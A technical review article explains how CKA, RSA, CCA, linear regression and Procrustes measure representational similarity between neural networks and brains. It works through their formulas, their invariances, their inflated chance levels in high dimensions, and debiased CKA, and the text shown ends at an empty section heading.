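# Biases of CKA, RSA, CCA and linear regression as measures of representational similarity in high dimensions

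## What the four measures compute

Representational similarity measures score how alike two systems are in their internal activity, whether the systems are two artificial neural networks, two brains, or a network and a brain. A researcher presents the same inputs to both, say 1,000 photographs, records the activity that each input evokes, and reduces the two sets of recordings to a single number, usually between 0 (nothing in common) and 1 (equivalent). Neuroscientists use these numbers to judge which network best models a brain region, or whether humans and monkeys represent objects in the same way. Machine learning researchers use them to test whether networks that start from different random weights learn the same internal features. The measures are appealing because they let researchers compare two systems by the information they process, even where the systems differ in lower-level detail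 (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023, *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*).

*Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023) surveys dozens of measures. Four are especially widely used: centered kernel alignment (CKA), representational similarity analysis (RSA), canonical correlation analysis (CCA) and linear regression. All four scores also depend on factors other than shared representation, including the number of samples, the number of recorded neurons, measurement noise and the choice of inputs. Most of these biases follow from the formulas, so this section presents the formulas first.

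### Two matrices over the same samples

Neurons are numbered arbitrarily, so neuron 17 in one system has no special correspondence to neuron 17 in another, and the two systems often have different numbers of neurons. Harvey, Larsen and Williams (2023) note in *Duality of Bures and Shape Distances with Implications for Comparing Neural Representations* that even when the sizes match, subtracting one table of activity from the other, entry by entry, gives a meaningless distance. The two systems do share the same list of inputs.

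So the activity of each system goes into a representation matrix, with one row per sample (an input) and one column per feature (a neuron, an artificial unit, or a voxel of a brain scan). X has n rows and $p_X$ columns; Y has the same n rows and $p_Y$ columns. Subtracting from each column its own mean makes the matrices *centered*. A toy pair with four samples and two features will serve throughout:

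$$X=\begin{pmatrix}2&1\\2&-1\\-2&1\\-2&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad Y=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\1&-2\\-1&2\\-1&-2\end{pmatrix}$$

Y is simply X with the first feature halved and the second doubled.

The *Gram matrix* $K_X = XX^\top$ is the n-by-n table of dot products between samples. In the toy X, the dot product of samples 1 and 2 is 2·2 + 1·(−1) = 3, while that of samples 1 and 4, which lie on opposite sides of the origin, is −5. The *covariance matrix* $X^\top X/n$ is the table of dot products between features, divided by n. For the toy X, it has the variances 4 and 1 on the diagonal and a covariance of 0 off the diagonal.

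A *principal component* is a direction in feature space, ranked by how much of the variance across samples lies along it. In the toy X, the first component runs along feature 1 and the second along feature 2. Each component has an *eigenvalue* proportional to the variance along it. The eigenvalues of the Gram matrix are n times the variances, which gives 16 and 4 for X. For Y, the eigenvalues along the same two features are 4 and 16.

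The *participation ratio* condenses the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$ into an effective number of dimensions:

$$\mathrm{PR}=\frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

For the toy X, the participation ratio is 20²/(16² + 4²) = 400/272, or about 1.5. Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024), in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, state that it ranges from 1, when only one eigenvalue is nonzero, to the rank of the matrix (the number of nonzero eigenvalues), when all the nonzero eigenvalues are equal. It can be far below the nominal dimension. A representation with one eigenvalue of 100 and ninety-nine eigenvalues of 1 occupies 100 directions but has a participation ratio of only 3.9.

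### Comparing samples with samples: CKA and RSA

One way around the missing match between neurons is to describe each system by the relations among its own samples and then to compare the two descriptions. Linear CKA does this with Gram matrices:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_X^2)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y^2)}}=\frac{\lVert Y^\top X\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

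Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The left-hand form is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices, with the entries of each written out as one long list. In *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019), which made CKA popular for neural networks, Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues point out that the right-hand form gives the same number from the features. Its numerator adds up the squared dot products between every feature of X and every feature of Y. For the toy pair, CKA is 128/272, or 0.47.

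Centering can change the score substantially. *Algorithms for Learning Kernels Based on Centered Alignment* (Cortes, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2012) compares the Gram matrix of two groups of points, which a straight line separates perfectly, with the Gram matrix of their group labels. After a constant is added to every dot product, the uncentered score is about 0.71 for groups of equal size, while the centered score is 1, as it should be.

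RSA comes from neuroscience and works with the distances between response patterns. *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014) explains that these distances show which distinctions among stimuli a system emphasizes and which it plays down. The procedure has two steps, and each involves a choice.

1. Compute the distance between every pair of samples within each system. The result is the representational dissimilarity matrix (RDM), an n-by-n table. Common distances are Euclidean distance, its square, and correlation distance (one minus the Pearson correlation between two response patterns).
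2. Compare the two RDMs. Since an RDM is symmetric with zeros on its diagonal, researchers usually take only the entries above the diagonal and compute a Pearson correlation, or a Spearman correlation, which uses only the rank order of the distances.

These choices can change the RSA score substantially, so a score means little unless the reader knows both. With squared Euclidean distances, samples 1 and 2 of the toy pair are 4 apart in X and 16 apart in Y, samples 1 and 3 are 16 and 4 apart, and samples 1 and 4 are 20 apart in both. Over all six pairs of samples, the Spearman correlation between the distances in X and Y is 0.50, while the Pearson correlation is −0.04.

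### Fitting one system to the other: CCA, regression and Procrustes

The alternative is to look for a map between the two feature spaces and to score how well the best map does.

CCA looks for a weighted sum of the features of X and a weighted sum of the features of Y that correlate as strongly as possible across the samples. That correlation is the first canonical correlation, $\rho_1$. The procedure then repeats, with the condition that each new weighted sum be uncorrelated with the earlier ones from the same system, until the smaller system runs out of dimensions. A common summary is the mean squared canonical correlation. With $p_X \le p_Y$, and with neither system having redundant features,

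$$\mathrm{CCA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{p_X}\sum_{i=1}^{p_X}\rho_i^2 .$$

CCA measures how much the subspaces spanned by the two systems overlap. The toy pair scores exactly 1, because each feature of Y is a multiple of a feature of X. A popular variant, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), applies CCA only to the largest principal components of each system, typically enough of them to account for 99% of the variance.

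The regression score is the share of the variance in one representation that a linear fit from the other explains. Predicting X from Y gives

$$R^2(Y\to X)=1-\frac{\min_B\lVert X-YB\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X\rVert_F^2},$$

where B is the matrix of regression weights. In this form the score is neither cross-validated nor regularized: the fit and the evaluation use the same samples, and large weights carry no penalty. The toy pair again scores 1. Unlike the other measures, regression has a direction. Suppose that a third system Z has a single feature with the values 1, −1, 1, −1. X predicts Z perfectly. Z recovers only the second feature of X, which holds 4 of the 20 units of variance, so the score in that direction is 0.2.

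Procrustes similarity allows only a rotation. One rotates X, with reflections permitted, until it lies as close as possible to Y, and measures the agreement that is left. After both matrices have been scaled to the same overall size, the score is

$$\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_*}{\lVert X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y\rVert_F},$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_*$, the nuclear norm, is the sum of a matrix's singular values (for a diagonal matrix with positive entries, simply the sum of those entries). The toy pair scores 16/20 = 0.8. Set beside the CKA of 0.47, the number reflects a difference in the numerators: CKA adds up the squares of the singular values of $X^\top Y$, and Procrustes adds up the values themselves.

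Procrustes similarity also has a twin among the scores that compare Gram matrices. Normalized Bures similarity, which has its roots in quantum information theory, is

$$\mathrm{NBS}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}\left[(K_X^{1/2}K_YK_X^{1/2})^{1/2}\right]}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(K_X)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y)}} .$$

In the duality paper, Harvey and colleagues prove that this equals the Procrustes similarity above. The score can therefore be interpreted either as the similarity after the best rotation or as a direct comparison of Gram matrices, and the second interpretation needs no change when the systems have different numbers of features. The formula resembles that of CKA, but on randomly generated matrices the two scores differed by as much as a factor of two or three.

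### What each score ignores

Each measure ignores some differences between systems. "Rotation" in the table includes reflections and any reordering of the neurons. "Uniform scaling" multiplies all activity by the same number. An invertible linear map can do both, and can also stretch some directions more than others, provided it shrinks none of them to zero.

| Measure | Rotation | Uniform scaling | Any invertible linear map |
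|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | ignored | ignored | counts |
| RSA, Euclidean distances | ignored | ignored | counts |
| RSA, correlation distance | counts | ignored | counts |
| CCA | ignored | ignored | ignored |
| Regression score | ignored | ignored | ignored for the predictor only |
| Procrustes similarity (normalized) | ignored | ignored | counts |

RSA with correlation distance is not invariant to rotation. The correlation between two response patterns is computed after subtracting each pattern's average over neurons, and a rotation changes that average.

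Researchers disagree about which differences between representations a similarity measure should count. The 2017 paper that proposed SVCCA argued for ignoring every invertible linear map. The next layer of a network can undo such a map by adjusting its weights, so the map doesn't affect what the network can compute. Kornblith and colleagues reply that it does affect how the network learns. Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, makes its fastest progress along directions of high variance, and networks trained from different starting points develop similar large principal components. A score that ignores all invertible linear maps can't distinguish two networks that agree only in their large components from two that agree only in their small ones. Kornblith and colleagues also prove that such a score becomes uninformative once there are as many features as samples.

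Both sides seem to have a point, at least about function, because a linear map harms a reader with limited precision but not one with unlimited precision.

### One formula for CCA, regression and CKA

The dispute is easier to see when the scores are written in a common form. Each principal component of X assigns a coordinate to every sample. The list of these n coordinates, scaled to length one, is an eigenvector of the Gram matrix. We write $u_i$ for the eigenvector from the i-th component of X and $v_j$ for the one from the j-th component of Y. The components belong to different feature spaces, but the eigenvectors can be compared because their entries correspond to the same samples. The squared dot product $\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2$ is the *overlap* of the two components. It equals the squared correlation between the two lists of coordinates, which is 1 if the components order and space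 the samples identically (up to sign) and 0 if they are uncorrelated.

Write $\lambda_i$ for the eigenvalues of X and $\mu_j$ for those of Y. Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$\mathrm{CCA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{p_X},\qquad R^2(Y\to X)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i},$$

$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}\lambda_i\mu_j\,\langle u_i,v_j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}} .$$

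CCA, CKA and linear regression all sum the same overlaps between components, but weight them differently. CCA weights them equally, however little variance a component carries. CKA multiplies each overlap by the eigenvalues of both components, and regression multiplies it by the eigenvalue from the predicted system only. In the toy pair, each component of X overlaps perfectly with one component of Y, so CCA and regression both give 1. CKA gives (16·4 + 4·16)/272 = 0.47, because the component with the larger variance in X has the smaller variance in Y, and vice versa.

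There is even a dial that runs from one score to the next. Canonical ridge, a regularized form of CCA, weights each overlap by

$$\frac{\lambda_i}{\lambda_i+\kappa_X}\cdot\frac{\mu_j}{\mu_j+\kappa_Y},$$

where $\kappa_X$ and $\kappa_Y$ set the strength of the penalty on large weights. With both at zero every overlap counts equally, which is CCA. Letting $\kappa_X$ grow without limit while $\kappa_Y$ stays at zero yields the regression score, and letting both grow yields CKA, given a suitable normalization in each case.

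Harvey and colleagues give these weights a practical meaning in their paper on decodable information. They consider two linear readouts, one from X and one from Y, trained to predict the same random target (one number per sample). The dot product of the two readouts, averaged over many random targets and normalized, equals linear CKA if the training penalizes large readout weights. It equals CCA if the training instead penalizes strong readout activity, provided the two systems have equal numbers of features and invertible covariance matrices. CKA therefore favors information that a downstream neuron could pick up with small weights, while CCA counts faint and strong signals equally.

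### How RSA and CKA meet

RSA with Spearman or Pearson correlation does not fit the sum above, yet RSA is closer to CKA than the separate histories of the two methods suggest. Williams (2025), in *An Equivalence Between Representational Similarity Analysis and Centered Kernel Alignment*, starts from the relation between squared Euclidean distances and dot products:

$$D_{ij}=K_{ii}+K_{jj}-2K_{ij} .$$

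Centering the RDM means subtracting from each entry the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then adding back the mean of the whole table. This removes $K_{ii}$, which is constant along a row, and $K_{jj}$, which is constant along a column, leaving −2 times the centered Gram matrix. The factor −2 appears in both systems and cancels in the cosine, so the cosine between two centered RDMs is exactly linear CKA. The result also holds for nonlinear CKA, which replaces the dot product with another similarity function. With a Gaussian function, for example, CKA matches centered RSA on distances that level off at a maximum.

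Typical RSA studies omit the centering, so their scores differ from CKA. For example, suppose three samples lie on a line at 1, −1 and 0 in one system and at 1, 1 and −2 in the other. The two lists are uncorrelated, so CKA is 0. The squared distances between samples are 4, 1, 1 and 0, 9, 9, and their cosine is 1/3. Williams notes that no arrangement of three points in a plane gives an uncentered score below 1/3. The score for the toy pair with four samples is also higher without centering, with an uncentered cosine of 0.79 and a CKA of 0.47.

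Using a Pearson correlation between RDMs does not replace the missing centering step, because it subtracts one overall mean from the distances, while centering subtracts a separate mean for each row and column. This difference is why the toy pair scores −0.04. Spearman correlation also discards the sizes of the distances, and Williams's proof does not cover it. The equivalence is useful for applying theory about one method to the other, but it does not justify comparing a published RSA score with a published CKA score.

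### Bias of estimation and bias of definition

The word "bias" covers two different problems with these scores, and they call for different remedies.

A *bias of estimation* is a systematic gap between the score computed from limited data and the score that complete data would give. Cortes and colleagues define centered alignment both as an average over the whole distribution of inputs and for a finite sample. They prove that the gap between the two shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of samples, but it can still be large at the sample sizes used in an actual experiment. Klabunde and colleagues stress the importance of debiased CKA when there are fewer samples than features. Debiased CKA replaces the standard estimator with one that corrects for the small number of samples.

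The data can be missing neurons as well as samples, since a neuroscientist may record only a few hundred neurons from a region that holds millions. Kang, Canatar and Chung (2025), in *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons*, treat this as a separate problem from trial-to-trial noise. The eigenvectors $u_i$ computed from the recorded neurons differ from those of the full population. This changes every overlap in the formulas above, and debiased CKA does not correct for it.

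A *bias of definition* remains even when the data are complete. If we replace the second feature of the toy X with sixteen identical copies of itself, the new system carries no information that the old one lacked, and CCA between the two, computed on the two dimensions they span, is still 1. But the eigenvalues change from 16 and 4 to 16 and 64, and CKA with the original falls to 0.47. More samples would not help, because 0.47 is the correct value of CKA for these two systems. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) explains more generally that scaling or duplicating features reweights their contributions to linear CKA, so networks that share the same underlying axes need not score 1.

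This weighting is useful for studying what a downstream area can easily read out, which depends partly on how many neurons are devoted to each signal. But it can mislead a study of which variables a system encodes at all, because two systems can have a low CKA even when they encode the same variables.

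## Theory: the chance score of unrelated representations

A similarity score means little without its chance level, the score expected from two unrelated representations. The chance level is above 0 for CCA, CKA and linear regression evaluated on its training samples, and it can approach or reach 1. It also depends on the numbers of samples and features, so experiments of different sizes can give different scores even when the representations compared in each are unrelated.

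### Theorem 1: with enough features, all representations score alike

In the most extreme case, shown by Kornblith and colleagues, a measure that is unchanged by invertible linear maps gives the same value to every representation of full rank when there are at least as many features as samples. Their Theorem 1 states that if X and Y are n-by-p matrices of rank n, Z is a third representation, and s is a measure with s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) for every invertible A, then s(X, Z) = s(Y, Z).

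1. The n rows of X are independent directions in a feature space of p dimensions. If p is larger than n, add p − n further rows that complete them to a basis. The result is a square, invertible matrix X′. Do the same for Y to get Y′.
2. Let A be the inverse of X′ times Y′. As a product of invertible matrices, A is invertible, and X′A = Y′.
3. The first n rows of that equation read XA = Y. Some invertible linear map therefore turns X into Y exactly, whatever the two matrices contain.
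4. Since s ignores such maps, s(X, Z) = s(XA, Z) = s(Y, Z).

Centering lowers the threshold by one. The rows of a centered matrix add up to zero, so the last row is determined by the others and the proof needs only the first n − 1 rows. With 1,000 samples, 999 features are enough.

The theorem's conditions are weak, as an example with three samples shows. Suppose system X gives a cat the coordinates (1, 0.1), a dog (1, −0.1) and a car (−2, 0), so that the two animals lie close together. System Y gives the cat (1, 0.1), the car (1, −0.1) and the dog (−2, 0), so that the cat lies close to the car instead. The groupings disagree, but the features of Y are exact linear combinations of those of X, with y₁ = −0.5x₁ + 15x₂ and y₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂, so CCA between the two is 1. The weight of 15 makes this possible by magnifying the small difference between cat and dog in X until it dominates. CKA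 is sensitive to such stretching and is about 0.25.

The condition is common in practice. Kornblith and colleagues point out that some layers of convolutional networks have more neurons than the training set has examples, and they find it unnatural for a similarity measure to need more data than training the network did.

### CCA and in-sample regression: about p/n

Below the threshold, the same problem is milder. The best linear prediction of a feature of X from Y is its projection onto the space spanned by the features of Y. After centering, each feature is a list of n numbers that sum to zero, so it lies in a space of n − 1 dimensions. The features of Y span $p_Y$ of these dimensions, and the regression score is the share of the squared length of X that lies in that span.

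If X has nothing to do with Y, its features point in random directions relative to the span. On average their squared length is spread evenly over all n − 1 dimensions, and the span catches its proportional share:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^2(Y\to X)\right]=\frac{p_Y}{n-1}\approx\frac{p_Y}{n}.$$

The formula gives the exact average over all possible shuffles of the samples of X, whatever the distribution of the data.

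The chance score of linear regression depends on the number of features in the predictor, not in the target. With 1,000 samples, 500 unrelated features explain half of the variance of a system with 10 features by chance, while those 10 explain only 1% of the variance of the 500. A researcher who compares the two directions could mistake this difference for evidence that the larger system contains the smaller one.

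CCA has the same chance level, with $p_Y$ as the number of features in the larger system. Kornblith and colleagues show that the mean squared canonical correlation equals the regression score after the features of X are replaced with uncorrelated features of equal variance, and the argument about random directions still holds after this replacement. SVCCA lowers the chance level by discarding components before the comparison, but the same formula applies, with the number of retained components in place of $p_Y$.

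### What cross-validation repairs

The score is inflated because the fit and the evaluation use the same samples. Cross-validation fits the weights on one part of the samples and computes the score on the rest. Weights that only captured coincidences in the training samples do not help predict new ones, so unrelated systems no longer score above 0 on average.

It usually falls below 0, because useless weights add error. For Gaussian features and m training samples, the expected held-out score of an unpenalized fit is

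$$-\frac{p_Y}{m-p_Y-1},$$

provided that m exceeds $p_Y+1$. With 800 training samples and 500 features this is −1.7. A penalty on large weights (ridge regression) shrinks the predictions toward the mean and brings the score back toward 0, and with more features than training samples some such constraint is unavoidable, since infinitely many sets of weights fit the training data perfectly.

Cross-validation corrects the chance level, but the score still depends on sample size. Suppose that Y accounts for 80% of the variance of X and the rest is independent noise. With the same 800 samples and 500 features, the in-sample score averages about 0.93 and the unpenalized held-out score about 0.47. Kornblith and colleagues raise a related objection to regularized CCA, which is that sample size would still bias the result even if one chose the penalty by cross-validation. They add that regularization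 improves predictions on new samples but makes the meaning of "similarity" less clear.

### CKA: the bias sits on the diagonal

CKA ignores rotations but not every invertible map, so Theorem 1 does not apply to it. It has a chance level all the same, and the Gram matrices show where it comes from. The numerator of CKA multiplies the two Gram matrices entry by entry and adds up the products:

$$\mathrm{tr}(K_XK_Y)=\sum_{i\neq j}(K_X)_{ij}(K_Y)_{ij}+\sum_i (K_X)_{ii}(K_Y)_{ii}.$$

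The off-diagonal entries compare different samples. If the two systems are unrelated, the products of matching off-diagonal entries are positive about as often as negative, so they largely cancel when summed. The diagonal entries compare each sample with itself and are squared lengths. These are positive in both systems, so their products cannot cancel.

Take independent Gaussian features with mean 0 and variance 1, with $p_1$ features in X and $p_2$ in Y. A sample's dot product with itself is then about $p_1$ in X. The dot product of two different samples averages 0, with a typical size of $\sqrt{p_1}$. The n diagonal products add up to about $n p_1p_2$, while the squares in the denominator add up to about $np_1^2+n^2p_1$ for X and $np_2^2+n^2p_2$ for Y. Dividing gives

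$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{np_1p_2}{\sqrt{(np_1^2+n^2p_1)(np_2^2+n^2p_2)}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{n}{p_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{n}{p_2}\right)}}.$$

With 1,000 samples and 500 features in each representation, the squared diagonal entries of one Gram matrix add up to 250 million and the squared off-diagonal entries to about 500 million. The chance level is the diagonal's share of the total, 250/750, or 0.33. With 10,000 features in each, the diagonal contributes 100 billion of the 110 billion total, and two sets of noise score 0.91.

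Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) trace the bias to the same diagonal terms in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. Only n of a Gram matrix's n² entries are on the diagonal, so their influence shrinks in proportion to 1/n as the number of samples grows. Adding features increases their influence, because the diagonal entries grow with p while the off-diagonal entries grow only with √p.

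The feature form of CKA has the same bias. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, 2026) prove that for independent systems with uncorrelated features of variance 1, the expected sum of squared covariances between the features of X and those of Y is $p_1p_2/(n-1)$. Each chance covariance is tiny, but two representations with 500 features each have 250,000 feature pairs to sum over. In their simulations, with 128 to 4,096 samples and 128 to 2,048 features, uncorrected scores of unrelated data rose with p/n for both Gaussian and heavy-tailed noise.

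### Correlated features: the participation ratio replaces p

Features in real systems are correlated, and then the bare number of features greatly overstates the chance level of CKA. An exact formula comes from asking what shuffling the samples of X does to its centered Gram matrix. Shuffling moves diagonal entries only to other places on the diagonal. Averaged over all orders, every diagonal entry therefore becomes $\mathrm{tr}(K_X)/n$. Each row of a centered Gram matrix sums to zero, so every other entry becomes $-\mathrm{tr}(K_X)/(n(n-1))$. Multiplying this average matrix by $K_Y$, entry by entry, gives a mean numerator of $\mathrm{tr}(K_X)\,\mathrm{tr}(K_Y)/(n-1)$. Shuffling leaves the denominator of CKA unchanged, and the quotient simplifies to

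$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{CKA}]=\frac{\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_X\,\mathrm{PR}_Y}}{n-1},$$

where $\mathrm{PR}_X$ and $\mathrm{PR}_Y$ are the participation ratios computed from the n samples at hand.

Statisticians have known this result for the RV coefficient since 1995, as Josse and Holmes (2013) recount in *Tests of independence and Beyond*. The RV coefficient is identical to linear CKA. Escoufier introduced it in the early 1970s to extend the squared correlation from single variables to groups of variables. For two single features, both participation ratios are 1 and the formula gives 1/(n − 1), the usual chance level of a squared correlation.

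The Gaussian formula is a special case. With p uncorrelated features, the participation ratio of n samples is about np/(n + p), which for 1,000 samples is 333 when p is 500 and 909 when p is 10,000. If the features are correlated and their participation ratio over unlimited data is γ, γ replaces p in the formula. A system with 10,000 features but a participation ratio of 20 has almost the same chance level for CKA as a system with 20 uncorrelated features. A low participation ratio doesn't lower the chance levels of CCA and in-sample regression, because these depend on the number of dimensions, regardless of how much variance each one carries.

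The table gives the chance levels for 1,000 samples, with the same kind of data on both sides.

| Features on each side | CCA | In-sample regression | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500, uncorrelated | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 10,000, uncorrelated | 1 | 1 | 0.91 |
| 10,000, correlated, participation ratio 20 | 1 | 1 | 0.02 |

These chance scores barely vary from one sample to the next. Bavaud (2022), in *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration*, averages over all rotations of one system's Gram matrix relative to the other's instead of over shuffles, obtains the same mean, and derives the variance:

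$$\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{CKA})=\frac{2\,(n-1-\mathrm{PR}_X)(n-1-\mathrm{PR}_Y)}{(n-2)(n-1)^2(n+1)}.$$

The standard deviations for the three rows of the table are about 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.001. A false score of 0.33 will therefore still be about 0.33 when the experiment is repeated with new random weights or new stimuli, so it will look robust. Comparing the score with a shuffled control does reveal the bias.

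The variance reaches zero when one participation ratio takes its largest possible value, n − 1. All samples are then equally far apart in that system, and its CKA with any Y is $\sqrt{\mathrm{PR}_Y/(n-1)}$ for every pairing of the samples. This is the closest CKA analogue of Theorem 1. Noise with very many features approaches this state, so with 1,000 samples it will score about 0.14 against any representation with a participation ratio of 20.

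Procrustes similarity has a higher chance level than CKA because it sums singular values without squaring them. For p uncorrelated features in each representation, with p much smaller than the number of samples n, the chance level is about $0.85\sqrt{p/n}$. With 20 features and 1,000 samples, it is 0.12, six times the value for CKA.

### Why RSA averages zero

Ordinary RSA avoids this inflation because it leaves out the diagonal of the RDM and subtracts the mean from the remaining distances. Across all shuffles of one system's samples, each pair of samples takes the place of every other pair equally often, so the average distance is the same at every position above the diagonal. Subtracting the mean makes these averages 0. Shuffling does not change the spread of the distances, so the denominator of the correlation stays constant and the average correlation with any other RDM is also 0. The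 same argument applies to Spearman correlation, because shuffling rearranges ranks in the same way as distances.

Including the diagonals of the RDMs would raise the score, because both diagonals are all zeros. Comparing RDMs by their cosine without subtracting the mean would raise it much more, because distances are never negative. Full centering, which turns the cosine into CKA, also gives unrelated representations the chance score of CKA, because it replaces the zeros on the diagonal with the squared lengths of the samples.

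Gröger and colleagues argue that geometric measures, including Procrustes and RSA, have a chance level that grows with p/n. This is true of Procrustes, but they define RSA as a Spearman correlation over the upper triangle, and its mean for unrelated representations is zero at every p.

Chance RSA scores average zero, but an individual score is still hard to judge because chance scores scatter around zero much more widely than a standard significance test assumes. The test would treat the 499,500 distances between the 1,000 samples of the running example as independent observations. They are not independent, because each sample contributes to 999 distances. If one photograph evokes an unusual response, all of its distances are large.

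For Gaussian data and squared Euclidean distances, half of the variance in the RDM comes from differences between samples in their average distance to all the others, regardless of how many features there are or how correlated they are. With only 1,000 such averages, the Pearson correlation between two unrelated RDMs has a standard deviation of about $0.5/\sqrt{999}$, or 0.016, compared with 0.0014 if the 499,500 distances were independent. The standard test assumes independence, so it would put a score of 0.03 at 21 standard errors from zero, when the correct figure is less than two.

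The valid test shuffles samples and has a long history outside neuroscience. *A Distance-Based Test of Association Between Paired Heterogeneous Genomic Data* (2013) describes the Mantel statistic as the correlation between the upper triangles of two distance matrices, which is RSA with a Pearson correlation. Mantel proposed the statistic in 1967, together with a permutation test. Josse and Holmes warn that the shuffling must reorder whole samples, so that the rows and columns of the distance matrix move together. Shuffling individual entries would break the dependence that the test must preserve.

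### From the RV coefficient to debiased CKA

If the bias of CKA comes from the diagonal entries, removing them should correct it. In 2008, Smilde and colleagues proposed the modified RV coefficient, which sets the diagonals of $XX^\top$ and $YY^\top$ to zero before computing the score. A study of gene activity had given them high RV values in almost every comparison. Yao, Zhang and Zou (2020) report in *A general index for linear and nonlinear correlations* that the inflation was worst for tables with far fewer rows than columns. Smilde and colleagues also derived the Gaussian chance level given above, with n + 1 in place of n. In their simulation, which Josse and Holmes describe, each table had 20 samples and 100 features. As the true correlation rose from zero to its maximum, the modified coefficient rose from about 0 to 1, while the original rose only from 0.85 to 0.99.

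Mayer and colleagues pointed out in 2011 that removing the diagonal does not remove all of the bias. The rows of a centered Gram matrix sum to zero, so its off-diagonal entries must be slightly negative on average to balance the diagonal. The product of two slightly negative averages is positive. For 20 centered samples and 100 Gaussian features on each side, this remainder alone produces a score of about 0.2. The value near 0 in the simulation is what one would expect if the random matrices were not centered. Mayer and colleagues instead replaced each squared correlation between features with the adjusted version that statisticians use for small samples, and their coefficient came closer to the true value in simulations.

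Machine learning researchers had meanwhile found a more complete solution. Josse and Holmes remark that the work on kernel measures seems to have overlooked the older literature on the RV coefficient. The kernel counterpart of that coefficient is the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which Gretton and colleagues introduced in 2005 to test whether two sets of variables are independent. For dot products, their estimate of HSIC is the numerator of CKA divided by (n − 1)². *Post-selection inference with HSIC-Lasso* (2020) notes that this estimate has a bias of order 1/n.

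Song, Smola and colleagues (2007), in *Supervised Feature Selection via Dependence Estimation*, gave an estimator with no bias at all. HSIC combines three averages, taken over pairs, triples and quadruples of independently drawn samples. The usual estimate also includes terms in which the same sample appears twice. The diagonal is one example, and centering creates others, because the mean that one subtracts from a sample partly consists of that sample. Song and colleagues average only over sets of distinct samples. Let $\tilde K_X$ be the Gram matrix $XX^\top$ with its diagonal set to zero, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of n ones. Then

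$$\mathrm{HSIC}_u(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K_X\tilde K_Y)+\frac{(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K_X\mathbf 1)(\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K_Y\mathbf 1)}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\,\mathbf 1^\top\tilde K_X\tilde K_Y\mathbf 1\right].$$

The first term is the numerator of the modified RV coefficient, computed without centering. The other two terms do the centering without using any sample twice. The formula requires at least four samples.

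Debiased CKA puts this estimator into the numerator and the denominator:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(X,Y)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_u(X,X)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_u(Y,Y)}}.$$

*Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) reports that Kornblith and colleagues adopted this correction in an updated version of their paper. They used an equivalent form that Székely and Rizzo had published in 2014. It subtracts from each off-diagonal entry of $\tilde K_X$ the sum of its row and the sum of its column, each divided by n − 2, and adds the sum of the whole table divided by (n − 1)(n − 2). The diagonal stays at zero. Debiased CKA is the cosine between two tables adjusted this way.

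The off-diagonal entries in each row of the adjusted table sum to zero, so their mean over the whole table is exactly zero. By the argument used for RSA, the mean score under shuffling is therefore also exactly zero, for any number of features. Since the score is a cosine, it ranges from −1 to 1.

Ordinary CKA cannot be negative, because its numerator is a sum of squares. Debiased CKA can be, because it leaves out the diagonal. An estimator that averages zero for unrelated systems and sometimes comes out above zero must also sometimes come out below it. A slightly negative debiased CKA therefore means no detectable similarity, and rounding such values up to 0 before averaging would bring back a positive bias.

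The toy pair from the previous section has a CKA of 0.47, just below the chance level of 0.49 for four samples with a participation ratio of 1.5 in each representation. Debiasing lowers its CKA to −0.04, the same as its RSA score with squared distances and a Pearson correlation. The two scores agree here because all the samples have the same length, so the extra centering has no differences between rows to remove. Four samples are too few for a reliable estimate.

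Murphy and colleagues tested the correction on larger random matrices. They compared a fixed matrix of 1,024 samples and 1,024 features with others that had between 10 and 250,000 features. Debiased CKA and the modified RV coefficient stayed near zero throughout, while ordinary CKA rose with the number of features. The Gaussian formula predicts a rise from 0.07 to 0.71. The predicted score cannot go much higher in this design because a chance score near 1 requires both matrices to have far more features than samples, and the fixed matrix has equal numbers of each.

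Debiased CKA still has some bias when the two systems' representations are related. Chun and colleagues point out that a quotient of unbiased estimates is itself biased, because division and square roots are nonlinear. They found this bias to be much smaller than the error from recording only some of a system's neurons.

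## Theory: how each measure weighs high- and low-variance directions

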